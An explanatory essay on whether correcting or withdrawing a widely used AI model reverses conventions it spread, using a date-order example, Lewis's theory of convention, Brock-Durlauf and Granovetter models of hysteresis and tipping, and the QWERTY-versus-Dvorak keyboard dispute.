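# Whether Retraining or Retiring an AI Model Reverses the Conventions It Seeded

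## What it would mean for a correction to undo a convention

An AI model that many people use can change how those people write, coordinate and judge. If its developer later retrains or withdraws it, the practices that depend on its continued influence fade, but others persist because each person now has a reason to do what everyone else does.

In an invented example, people in one country write the month first, so 3/4 means March 4. A popular assistant starts putting the day first in the letters, invoices and spreadsheets it drafts. Users complain and correct the dates at first, then stop. After a couple of years, most people also write the day first by hand, because anyone who reads 3/4 now has to guess, and the safest guess is the order everyone else seems to use. The assistant has seeded the practice, meaning that it started or spread it, whether or not the developer intended this. The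 developer then decides that the date order was a fault and corrects it. People may gradually return to writing the month first, or they may keep writing the day first even though the assistant no longer does.

### What makes a practice a convention

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). In his first, rough definition, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention in a population if everyone acts that way, expects the others to, and prefers to do so provided the others do. The preference is conditional because the situation is a coordination problem, where people gain by fitting their actions together and more than one way of doing so would work.

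The usual example of a convention is which side of the road to drive on. If a driver scores 1 for keeping to the same side as everyone else and 0 for keeping to the other, neither side is better in itself, and nobody gains by switching alone. Lewis called the result a "metastable self-perpetuating system" in which people conform, so others expect them to conform, so they go on conforming.

Later in the book, Lewis gives a fuller and stricter definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. People must have roughly the same preferences, each must want everyone to conform if all but one do, and there must be an alternative they would have wanted in the same way. All of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis settled on a modified version that allows occasional exceptions, but most of the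 later debate is about the version without them. Critics have attacked nearly every clause. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak it by convention, even though they know of no alternative. People who never noticed that their assistant had picked a date order are in much the same position, so the strict version would exclude cases that matter here.

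A convention, loosely defined, is a regular way of acting that each person prefers to follow as long as enough others do. It is self-enforcing when people's own interest in matching others keeps it going, without outside reward, punishment or prompting.

### Practices that only look like conventions

A sanction-dependent norm is a rule people follow because breaking it brings punishment or disapproval, and it weakens when these stop. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, traces the difference between conventions and social norms to people's interests. Under a convention, people's interests align, and someone who deviates mostly hurts himself, as when he bows where everyone else shakes hands and feels awkward. Social norms arise where a person could gain at the group's expense, by skipping dues or wasting energy, so something has to hold people to the rule.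 Suppose the assistant had underlined every month-first date in red, and managers had sent back any document with red in it. People might then have written the day first only to avoid having their documents sent back, and could have stopped once the assistant no longer underlined the dates.

A practice can still be a convention when people are punished for breaking it. American police fine people for driving on the left, and Lewis thought this made no important difference. Suppose the fine lowers a driver's payoff by *f*, on the same scale as before. If everyone else drove on the left, joining them would earn 1 − *f* and staying on the right would earn 0, so any driver would still join them as long as *f* was less than 1. Lewis also expected conventions to turn into norms over time, as people come to reproach those who break them. A seeded convention could gain this second support after the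 model had helped establish it, and correcting the model would leave the reproaches in place.

*Convention for One* (O'Connor, 2026) argues that a single person can have something very like a convention, one that coordinates her past and future selves. In one example, a woman tips over her medicine bottle at night so that she will know in the morning that she has taken her pill. Such private habits are usually easier to change than group conventions, since only one person's expectations have to change. Some are still hard to change. A doctoral student who has learned one programming language will stick with it because learning another is work. An assistant could leave millions of people with the same private habit, such as a particular layout for to-do lists, and from outside this would look just like a convention. But any of them could drop the habit without losing anything by differing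 from the others.

Finally, people keep some practices because they work better. O'Connor draws a contrast from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account. A child who copies a parent's use of a knife to slice bread does so because forks slice bread badly, whereas a child who copies "gesundheit" is following precedent. Similarly, file names that begin with the year sort in order of time, so a person who learned that trick from the assistant would keep it even if nobody else used it. Its survival after a correction would show that it is useful, not that people are stuck with it.

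### Three corrections

Retiring the assistant means withdrawing it from service, which ends its direct influence. Retraining means changing its behaviour, or replacing it with a successor trained differently, while people keep using it. The developer can make the new version neutral, so that it follows the user's own date order or spells out the month. Alternatively, the developer can make it favour the old practice and write the month first for everybody.

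These interventions differ considerably because an assistant that drafts much of a country's paperwork also produces many of the dates that people have to read. Retiring it takes those dates out of circulation and leaves people to match one another. In a country that has already switched, a neutral version that copies its users will mostly write the day first, which helps maintain the new order. Only the version that favours the old practice works against the new one. Even then, Lewis's point about the police applies: an incentive against an established convention fails if people's interest in matching each other is stronger. And while that version is promoting the old practice, 3/4 becomes ambiguous again, which is a real problem for readers.

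### The argument that the shift remains

The case for expecting a seeded convention to survive its correction can be put in four lines.

1. The model shifts how people act.
2. The shift becomes self-enforcing.
3. Correcting the model removes only the first push.
4. So the shift remains after the correction.

In another of Lewis's examples, four campers who keep covering the same ground in search of firewood agree that each will take a different direction. At first they stick to the agreement because they promised. Years later, they have forgotten the promise, and a newcomer who never made it has replaced one of them. Each camper still takes his own direction, because nobody else will be searching there. The practice has outlasted the promise that started it, which is an example of hysteresis, where removing a cause does not undo its effect.

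But Lewis also gives a counterexample from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio. The telephone system there used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on a convention that the original caller would call back. The convention lasted about a decade and ended when the cutoffs did, because the cutoffs had not only started it but were also the recurring situation that gave it a point. Premise 3 fails in the same way wherever the model is part of the situation. An office's convention about who checks the assistant's drafts will end when the assistant is retired, whereas a convention about how to write dates can continue because people still need to read them.

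Each premise needs its own evidence. For premise 1, researchers can compare people who used the model with similar people who did not, or count day-first dates before and after its release. Either way, they have to count only dates that people wrote themselves. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) warns against confusing a change in a person with the absence of a tool. If the assistant wrote all the day-first dates, they will stop appearing when it is retired, but this will not reverse a human convention because people never adopted one.

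Premise 2 is the hardest to test, because a practice can persist without being self-enforcing. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 86 medical students trained on a diagnostic task, some of them with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one class of cases. After the AI was removed, the students who had used it got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% for the other students. On new, ambiguous cases, they chose the answer that fitted the AI's error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. The students were classifying cases rather than trying to agree with each other, so this large after-effect did not depend on any interest in matching.

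Much of the evidence on what happens after AI assistance ends is also about individuals. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who lost access to an AI after 10 to 15 minutes of help with arithmetic or reading did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, people were better at telling true claims from false ones while an AI was helping, but their accuracy on new items without it fell from week to week. Neither result shows whether a group would maintain a practice after the model is gone. To test that, experimenters need to have people interact with each other after the model's removal and vary what they expect of one another. The practice is a convention if people's behaviour changes with those expectations.

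A rival view of conventions would explain premise 2 differently. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) define a convention as behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, without requiring any payoff from matching. Their test is whether swapping the examples in someone's memory would change what that person does. They agree with Lewis's followers that changing an established convention generally takes collective action, but the two accounts seem to differ over a corrected assistant. If conventions depend on precedent, every month-first date the assistant writes adds a little weight to the old order. In Lewis's game, those dates change nobody's behaviour until readers expect enough other people to write that way too.

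Premise 3 is about the correction itself, so it depends on what the new model produces, how much of what people read comes from it, and whether the old output remains in templates and archives. Word counts that span several generations of models help here. Older technologies that supposedly locked people in, especially the QWERTY keyboard, are relevant to whether the whole pattern ever occurs, but they cannot show that an AI model has produced it.

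### The old level and the level there would have been

Reversal is the return of a population's behaviour to what it would have been without the model's influence. The baseline that fits this definition is an estimate of how the population would behave now without that influence, although people also use "baseline" to mean its behaviour before the model arrived.

Let *x*(*t*) be the share of people who write the day first at time *t*, and *x*₀(*t*) the share who would have done so had the assistant never existed. What remains of the assistant's effect is the gap between them:

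*R*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) − *x*₀(*t*)

Reversal means that *R*(*t*) has returned to zero. A return to the old level means only that *x*(*t*) equals *x*(0), the share before the launch. Suppose 20% of people in a country wrote the day first before the assistant launched, 70% did at the peak, and 20% did again five years after the correction. If foreign trade would have raised the share to 35% by then, the country is 15 points below where it would have been without the assistant. If the share would instead have fallen to 5%, 15 points of the assistant's effect remain, even though a chart of the raw numbers would show a full recovery.

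Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues build their framework on this kind of comparison between two histories. They also split any change in the gap into its two sources. Between times *t*₁ and *t*₂ it equals

[*x*(*t*₂) − *x*(*t*₁)] − [*x*₀(*t*₂) − *x*₀(*t*₁)]

so a gap can close because the affected people moved back or because the comparison group caught up with them. A shrinking gap is therefore not enough to show that anyone abandoned the new practice. In an experiment, a control group supplies the estimate of *x*₀. A model that a whole country uses leaves no untouched group, and researchers have to fall back on earlier trends, or on places that used the model less. I would expect many disputes about reversal to be disputes about that estimate.

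Spanish spelling shows that usage can return to its old level without anyone undoing whatever first changed it. In *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, Ye and Zino (2024) trace the adverb meaning "only" through two centuries of print. Writers used "solo" at the start of the 19th century, had mostly switched to "sólo" by its end, and returned to "solo" in the 2010s. Ye and Zino suggest that the unaccented form may have won because it is easier to type on US keyboards.

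### Conduct and values

Everything so far concerns what people do, which can change without a change in what they value. This is because a person needs only expectations about what others will do to follow a convention, as the review of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains with the example of driving. The person doesn't have to believe that the practice is good or that people ought to follow it. Lewis made a similar point about language. A man may love the language of his fathers and still speak that of their conquerors, since few people would give up communication for the sake of the mother tongue.

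Norms that depend on sanctions can also differ from the values of the people who follow them. Bicchieri points to many studies that fail to find the expected link between people's personal convictions and their behaviour. People's beliefs about what their group approves of do predict behaviour, and people will act on those beliefs even when they are personally indifferent or opposed.

In the date example, most people might still prefer the month first but keep writing the day first after the assistant stopped interfering, because each expects the others to. A developer who surveyed their preferences might therefore wrongly conclude that the old order would return. The reverse is also possible. If the assistant had persuaded people that the day-first order was more logical, they might still think so long after they had gone back to writing the month first.

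## How a practice can outlast the push that started it

The day-first date order could survive the assistant's correction for much the same reason that a steel needle stays magnetic after the magnet that touched it is gone. Each atom in the needle behaves like a tiny magnet that can point one of two ways. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, while heat knocks them out of line. The outside magnet pushes them all in one direction, and once most of them point that way, they hold one another in place. Undoing this takes a strong enough push in the opposite direction, or enough heat to stop the atoms from lining up.

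Because of this hysteresis, the present push alone does not determine the needle's state. With no outside magnet nearby, the needle may be magnetized in either direction, depending on what happened to it earlier.

*Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) reviews models in which people replace the atoms. Each person chooses between two options, and the pull to match other people replaces the force between neighbouring atoms. An incentive that affects everyone, such as a price, replaces the outside magnet, and inconsistency in people's choices replaces heat.

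As with Lewis's campers, nobody has to remember the original push for its effect to last. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations of AI agents that have no individual memory. After stubborn agents that always hold one opinion join and then leave, the others can remain stuck with that opinion because they conform to each other.

### The pull to match and the push from outside

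The economists Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, built a model of this kind for human choices. A person weighs what others are expected to do, any outside incentive, and a random element that covers everything else. Applied to the assistant, it has four quantities:

- *m* is the share of people using the new practice minus the share using the old one, so it runs from −1 (everyone uses the old) to +1 (everyone uses the new).
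- *J* is the strength of the pull to match others.
- *h* is the assistant's push, positive when it favours the new practice and negative when it favours the old.
- *β* is how sharply people respond to an advantage. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they always take the better option.

The probability that a person picks the new practice is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(*Jm* + *h*)))

Since *m* is *P* minus (1 − *P*), and since people's expectations have to match what people actually do, the population can only settle where

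*m* = tanh(β(*Jm* + *h*))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero. (Bouchaud writes the same equation with β/2 in place of β, so thresholds in his review look twice as large.)

Only the products βJ and βh matter, and both are easier to understand as probabilities. If half the population uses each practice, a push of βh = 0.3 raises a person's chance of choosing the new one from 50% to about 65%. If everyone else uses the new practice and the assistant is neutral, a person matches them about 95% of the time when βJ is 1.5 and about 83% of the time when it is 0.8. This seemingly modest difference determines whether the assistant's effect lasts after the assistant is gone.

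If the population starts evenly split with no push and a few people switch by chance, *m* rises slightly above zero. For small *x*, tanh(*x*) is about equal to *x*, so an imbalance of *m* leads to a new imbalance of about βJ × *m*. The imbalance shrinks back to zero if βJ is less than 1, but if βJ is greater than 1, it grows until a stable majority has settled on one practice. The further βJ is above 1, the larger that majority is. The even split is still a solution of the equation in this case, but an unstable one.

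### A strong pull

With βJ = 1.5 and no push, the two stable states are *m* ≈ −0.86, where about 7% of people write the day first, and *m* ≈ +0.86, where about 93% do. Suppose the country starts in the first state and the assistant then pushes for the day-first order with βh = 0.3. That push eliminates the old state, and the population moves to *m* ≈ 0.94. When the developer retires the assistant, *m* falls only to 0.86. The table follows this population, and one with a weaker pull, through several corrections, giving the value of *m* at which each settles and, in brackets, the share of day-first writers.

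| Stage | βh | Strong pull (βJ = 1.5) | Weak pull (βJ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 0 | −0.86 (7%) | 0 (50%) |
| Assistant favours day first | +0.3 | 0.94 (97%) | 0.69 (85%) |
| Assistant retired or neutral | 0 | 0.86 (93%) | 0 (50%) |
| Assistant mildly favours month first | −0.1 | 0.80 (90%) | −0.39 (30%) |
| Assistant strongly favours month first | −0.3 | −0.94 (3%) | −0.69 (15%) |

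Somewhere between −0.1 and −0.3, the strong-pull population flips back. To find the exact point, turn the equation around so that it gives the push needed to hold the population at any given *m*:

βh = artanh(*m*) − βJ*m*

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. As the counter-push grows, *m* slides down from 0.86. It can go on sliding only until the right-hand side reaches its lowest value, because no stronger counter-push is compatible with a day-first majority. At that lowest point the slope of the right-hand side is zero:

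1/(1 − *m*²) − βJ = 0, so *m*² = 1 − 1/βJ

For βJ = 1.5 this gives *m*² = 1/3 and *m* ≈ 0.577, which means about 79% of the population writes the day first. Substituting this *m* into the equation gives βh ≈ 0.658 − 0.866 = −0.208. A stronger counter-push flips the population to the old practice.

The change at that point is abrupt. At βh = −0.20, the population still settles with about 82% writing the day first, but at −0.22 only about 4% do. A developer who raised the counter-push in small steps would see very little effect before reaching that point, and might well stop just short of it.

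By symmetry, a push has to exceed +0.208 to dislodge the old practice. A stronger pull raises this threshold. At βJ = 2 it is about 0.53, so the assistant's push of 0.3 would never have changed the country's date order. For a push of that size to dislodge an established practice and leave a lasting change, βJ has to lie between 1 and roughly 1.65. The most rigid conventions are therefore hard to remove, but they are also difficult to establish unless the model arrives before any convention has formed. The population then starts near an even split, and a very small push decides which practice it adopts.

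### A weak pull

With βJ = 0.8, people start out evenly split between the date orders. The same push of 0.3 raises *m* to about 0.69, still a large effect. Without any pull to match one another, the push would raise *m* to only about 0.29, so people's influence on one another more than doubles the effect. But the effect disappears when the push ends. A large shift while the assistant is running is therefore poor evidence that the shift will last.

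The return can also be slow enough to look like persistence. Suppose that people reconsider their date order from time to time, and call the average interval between one person's reconsiderations a round. In the simplest version of the dynamics, which Bouchaud also uses, *m* changes at the rate

d*m*/d*t* = tanh(β(*Jm* + *h*)) − *m*

After the assistant's retirement, *m* takes about nine rounds to fall from 0.69 to 0.1. With no pull, it would take about two. If people rethink their date order once a year, a survey three years after the correction would still find many day-first dates, even though the population was returning to an even split.

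Corrections can also go too far here. The mild counter-push that barely moves the strong-pull population lowers this one to 30% day first, well below the 50% it would have had without the assistant.

A supposedly neutral successor may not be neutral either. If its default is whatever most people now write, its push grows with *m* and so adds to the pull. Adding 0.3 to a βJ of 0.8, for example, gives a total of 1.1, and the population settles at *m* ≈ 0.50, with about 75% still writing the day first. If the developer had withdrawn the assistant without replacing it, the day-first majority would have faded.

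### How long the push lasts

In the strong-pull country, the effect of making the assistant neutral depends on whether more than half of people already write the day first. Under the push of 0.3, the day-first share takes nearly four rounds to climb from 7% to 20% and more than eight to reach half, but only about three more to reach 90%. If the developer makes the assistant neutral when the share is 45%, it falls back to 7%, but at 55% it keeps rising to 93%, even though nothing is promoting the new order any more.

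A correction that favours the old practice gives the developer some extra time. A counter-push of −0.1 moves the unstable point from an even split to about 60% day first, so the correction still works if the population has gone a little past halfway. After that, the developer needs a counter-push beyond −0.208, but only temporarily. At −0.3, it takes a bit more than eight rounds to bring the population from 93% day first back to half, and the old practice can then recover without help.

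Simulations have found similar effects of timing. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) added 80 AI agents with an opposing view to a simulated human population and withdrew them after 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Withdrawal at round 10 left opinion about 1% above the level without AI agents, compared with 5.5% at round 30. Even the larger effect was a small shift rather than a reversal, so it looks more like opinions hardening where they were than like a population crossing a threshold.

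Lambiotte (2026) found a much sharper cutoff, through a different mechanism, in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Simulated people work with or without AI and tend to copy peers who do better. Their skill grows with practice and erodes when they rely on AI. Lambiotte temporarily doubled the benefit of AI-assisted work, then returned it to its original level. When the boost lasted 15 units of time, none of the 20 runs stayed at high AI use. At 16 units 30% did, and from 17 units all of them did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the cutoff is around four months. It fell from about 37 units to 11 as skills eroded faster. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so the existence of a cutoff is more informative than its length in months.

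People in those simulations are stuck because they have lost the skill they would need to work alone, not because they gain anything from matching each other. Lambiotte started several populations with the same average skill and 70% of people using AI. Some returned to independent work and others ended with everyone using AI, depending on whether the skill was held by the non-users or the AI users, so counting users would not have been enough to predict the outcome. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), which also models lost ability, recommends protected practice and deliberate retraining of people, because removing the AI does not restore the skills they have lost. Practice and retraining would not help with date orders, because everyone in the day-first country still knows how to write the month first.

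### People with different thresholds

So far everyone has had the same pull and the same incentive. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) instead gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds running from 0 to 99 and one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person, so an almost identical crowd would produce one rioter instead of 100.

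Suppose the second crowd is an office, and joining the riot means writing dates with the day first. Granovetter's simple version leaves out people who stop, so suppose also that people go back to writing the month first when fewer others than their threshold write the day first. The office can then settle at either one day-first writer or 100. To move it from one to 100, the assistant only has to get one of the two people whose threshold is 2 to write the day first until the other joins. Everyone else then follows in turn. Correcting the assistant at that point changes nothing, because each person sees 99 colleagues writing the day first.

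In an office like the first crowd, all 100 people would have switched without any assistant. After the correction, the two offices look identical, but the assistant had a lasting effect in only one of them.

A mixed group can also reverse only partly. If one person with a threshold of 50 goes back to writing the month first for good, the person with a threshold of 99 sees only 98 others writing the day first and goes back too, then the person with 98, and so on down. The reversal stops with 50 people still writing the day first, whereas a population of identical people could not stop partway. Granovetter describes a similar "reverse bandwagon" that can start when rioters leave one crowd for another.

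For larger groups, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less. If a share *r*(*t*) has adopted the practice at one step, the share at the next step is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the group can settle wherever *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter worked this out for thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2 points, the number of rioters in a crowd of 100 creeps up to about six. Just past that value it jumps to nearly 100.

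The same curve shows that the point of no return can be well below half the population. With a standard deviation of 10 points, adoption stays below 1% if nothing disturbs the group. But if an assistant pushes adoption past about 14%, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there, so a developer who treated 50% as the warning line would act far too late.

When thresholds vary widely enough, the group has only one stable state and returns to it after any temporary push, much as the population with βJ = 0.8 does. If the thresholds average 50%, this happens once their standard deviation exceeds about 40 points, because the curve *F* is then never steep enough to produce two stable states. Bouchaud reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of models, in which enough diversity in people's preferences makes the hysteresis disappear.

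Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021), in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, warn that the usual coordination game encourages too much optimism about tipping a population into a new norm, because it assumes that everyone has the same preferences. They write about campaigns for greener behaviour, but the warning applies equally to conventions that a model seeds by accident. A model's push may convert the people who were nearly willing anyway and then stall.

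The exact distribution of thresholds matters less if people are a little erratic. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour more predictable. In the office that stalled at one person, for example, someone who tries the day-first order on a whim can fill the gap.

### Who sees whom

In Brock and Durlauf's equation, as used here, everyone responds to the population average. Bouchaud defends this assumption where the average is public, as with book sales or opinion polls. But nobody publishes the national share of day-first dates, and people mostly see the dates that their colleagues, relatives and bank write.

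Granovetter illustrates the effect of friends' influence with a person whose threshold is 50% in a crowd where 48 out of 100 have joined. If they count everyone equally, they stay out. But if they have 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and count each friend double, the share they perceive is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and they join. After a correction, someone in an office that writes the day first could likewise stick with the new order while the country as a whole was abandoning it.

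Chance differences between groups add to this. Granovetter imagined a city with an even spread of thresholds, where crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds would contain no one willing to start a riot, and another 14% would have one starter but no one with a threshold of 1 to join them. So just over half would end with at most one person rioting, while other crowds from the same city could riot in large numbers. Similarly, offices that had the same assistant and the same correction could end up with different date orders by chance.

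Local contact can keep such differences going. Ye and Zino give the example of wedding rings, which Dutch Protestants wear on the right hand and Dutch Catholics on the left. Local contact can also help a better practice spread. Bouchaud explains that if one option has an advantage, a pocket of people using it can grow at its edges until the option takes over, even where a change across the whole population at once would have stalled. He suggests subsidising a beneficial practice in a few places, or making it compulsory there. A developer whose counter-push was too weak for the whole country could likewise concentrate it on one region or industry, provided that the old practice had some advantage that would help it spread from there.

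In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) found in simulations that contact patterns also affect how easily a committed minority can overturn a convention. When everyone responds to the average, random drift can eventually overturn one too, but Bouchaud calculates that the wait grows exponentially with population size.

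### When one practice is better

In the worked cases, neither date order was better. In reality, one practice usually has some advantage, and this acts as a push that remains after any correction to the assistant. If the old practice is better by more than 0.208 on the βh scale, the strong-pull country will return to it once the assistant stops promoting the new one. If the new practice is better by more than that, people would have adopted it anyway, and the assistant only sped up the change. The assistant can permanently seed a practice only when the difference is small enough for the pull to match others to outweigh it.

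That range can include practices that are clearly worse. De, Nau and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures*, let people weigh the payoff of each practice against the benefit of being in the majority. Say the better practice has a payoff advantage of *d*, and people give conformity a weight of *c* between 0 and 1. When only the majority gets any benefit from conforming, the better practice can spread from a minority only if

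*c* < *d* / (1 + *d*)

Payoffs in this model lie between 0 and 1, so an advantage of *d* = 0.5 is large. Even then, the better practice fails to spread if people give conformity a weight of more than one third. Since *d* is always below 1, the better practice never spreads from a minority if conformity has a weight of one half or more. A population that an AI model had moved to an inferior practice could therefore stay there after the correction, even if everyone could see that the old practice was better.

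Some practices lose their value as they spread. People who want their writing to stand out avoid a phrase once everybody uses it, which makes *J* negative. The equation then has only one solution for any push, so a correction always undoes the shift. In Lambiotte's simulations, AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as more people rely on AI. When this effect was strong enough, a lasting mixture of users and non-users replaced the two stable states.

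### Whether real pulls are strong enough

Some evidence suggests that social influence among people can be strong enough for hysteresis. In *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria in Economies with Social Interactions*, Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011) fitted a model of this general type to data on teenage smoking. They found strong influence within schools and within smaller groups of friends, and the strengths they estimated often allowed more than one stable outcome.

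Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, studied how fast changes happen. The peak speed of a change should be proportional to its duration raised to the power −2/3 if imitation is close to the critical strength, and −1 if there is no imitation. They estimated powers of about −0.71 for falling birth rates in European countries, −0.62 for the spread of mobile phones and −0.64 for the fading of applause after concerts, which suggests that imitation mattered in all three cases. But the method assumes that imitation is near the critical strength, so it cannot show whether a given population was above or below it. Some of the applause faded smoothly, while some stopped abruptly.

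Smoking and applause differ greatly from date formats, and the pull of peers will vary from one practice to the next. The equation suggests a rough test. At the dividing line, βJ = 1, a person whose peers all do the same thing, with no outside push, goes along with them about 88% of the time. Practically every driver would exceed that rate when choosing a side of the road. Someone picking a synonym in an email may well fall below it, even if all their colleagues favour the same word. Experimenters can measure the rate directly by varying what the rest of a group does, or they can switch a machine's influence on and off and see whether the group returns to its earlier practice.

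## What the QWERTY keyboard dispute does and does not show

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a practice that outlived its cause. An inventor arranged its letters in the 1870s to suit one kind of typewriter. Manufacturers stopped making that kind about a century ago, but most people still use the layout. Economists have argued about the case since 1985, mostly over whether QWERTY beat a better keyboard.

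### How touch typing fixed the layout

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. In Sholes's typewriter, metal bars swung up to strike the paper from below, and jammed if the typist hit keys in quick succession. The typist could not see the printing point, so a jam could produce a string of repeated letters that she noticed only when she lifted the carriage. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, partly by moving the keys out of alphabetical order to reduce jams. The arms maker Remington made the final changes in 1873.

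By the 1890s, preventing typebar jams was becoming less of a reason to use QWERTY, because some newer machines carried their type on a wheel or sleeve and had no typebars. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

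David's explanation is that once people learned to touch type, a typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire typists who knew its keyboard, and a typist's skill was worth more if many offices owned matching machines. He called this technical interrelatedness. It led to economies of scale, because each new QWERTY typist or machine made the system cheaper for the next user. The investment in training was also quasi-irreversible. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

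QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with probably not many more than 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. David thought expectations could have magnified this lead, since a system can win merely because buyers expect it to.

All of this supports the claim that a standard can persist after the original reason for it has gone. David separately claimed that the industry had settled on "the *wrong* system". He pointed to a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

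### Arthur's model of increasing returns

David drew on the work of the economist Brian Arthur, who published the fullest version of his model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Each person starts with a favourite, but a technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

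Suppose half of all typists prefer layout A and half prefer layout B, each by 2.5 points, and every earlier user of a layout adds 1 point to its value. The first five people prefer A, B, A, A and A. Each takes their favourite, so A is three users ahead. If the sixth person prefers B, choosing it would gain them 2.5 points but lose them 3, so they choose A, as does everyone after them. With different early users, B could have taken the rest of the market in the same way.

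Neither layout is better in this example, so the lock-in does no harm overall. Arthur used a second example to show how a worse technology could win. The table gives the payoff to the next adopter.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

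The first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A. A's payoff rises to 11 after ten people have chosen it and to 20 after a hundred. B's payoff is still 4, so nobody has any reason to try it. But if the first hundred had all chosen B, the next person would get 34 from it.

### The trials of the Dvorak layout

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis disputed David's second claim. They found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak and concluded that it was about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason magazine, repeats the case and describes how hard it was to find the Navy study that other authors had cited. They eventually got a copy from an organization of Dvorak enthusiasts.

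In that study, 14 Navy typists retrained on the Dvorak layout for two hours a day. They started at 32 words per minute and reached 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists started at 29 words per minute and gained 28% after further training on QWERTY.

The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak typists. The experimenters also measured the two groups' gains differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but used averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group because three of its typists had started with a net score of zero. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Doubling that gain to 56% would still leave it below the Dvorak group's 75%, but averaging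 the last four tests hid a further improvement that nobody can calculate from the report.

Dvorak also had a stake in the result. He owned the patent on the keyboard and had received at least $130,000 in grants for his earlier studies. He was a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and according to a later researcher, Earle Strong, he ran the experiment himself.

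Strong ran his own trial for the General Services Administration, which was considering Dvorak for federal offices, and published it in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then kept training while ten equally skilled typists practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

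Strong may not have been impartial either. A post on the Straight Dope message board, *Dvorak keyboard*, quotes a 1949 letter in which he opposed buying the new keyboards and retraining typists, and mentioned material he had developed for increasing output on the standard keyboard. His trial also tested only people who already knew QWERTY. It is good evidence on whether a government office should have switched in the 1950s, but it cannot settle which layout would have been better for a beginner to learn.

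Later studies found small differences. Six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY, while typists at Oregon State University in 1978 reached 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither study included a comparison group that got extra practice on QWERTY, and such a group would probably have made Dvorak look worse. Ergonomic studies of hand and finger movements found the two layouts within a few percentage points of each other. Dvorak may have a slight advantage, but the evidence does not support anything close to a ten-day payback.

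Liebowitz and Margolis added that, at that rate, retraining would repay its cost at least 23 times in a year, and employers with large typing pools would hardly have ignored such a return. David had already suggested that they might, because an employer who pays for a general skill can lose it when the typist takes another job. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, even an employer whose typists left after three months would have made money.

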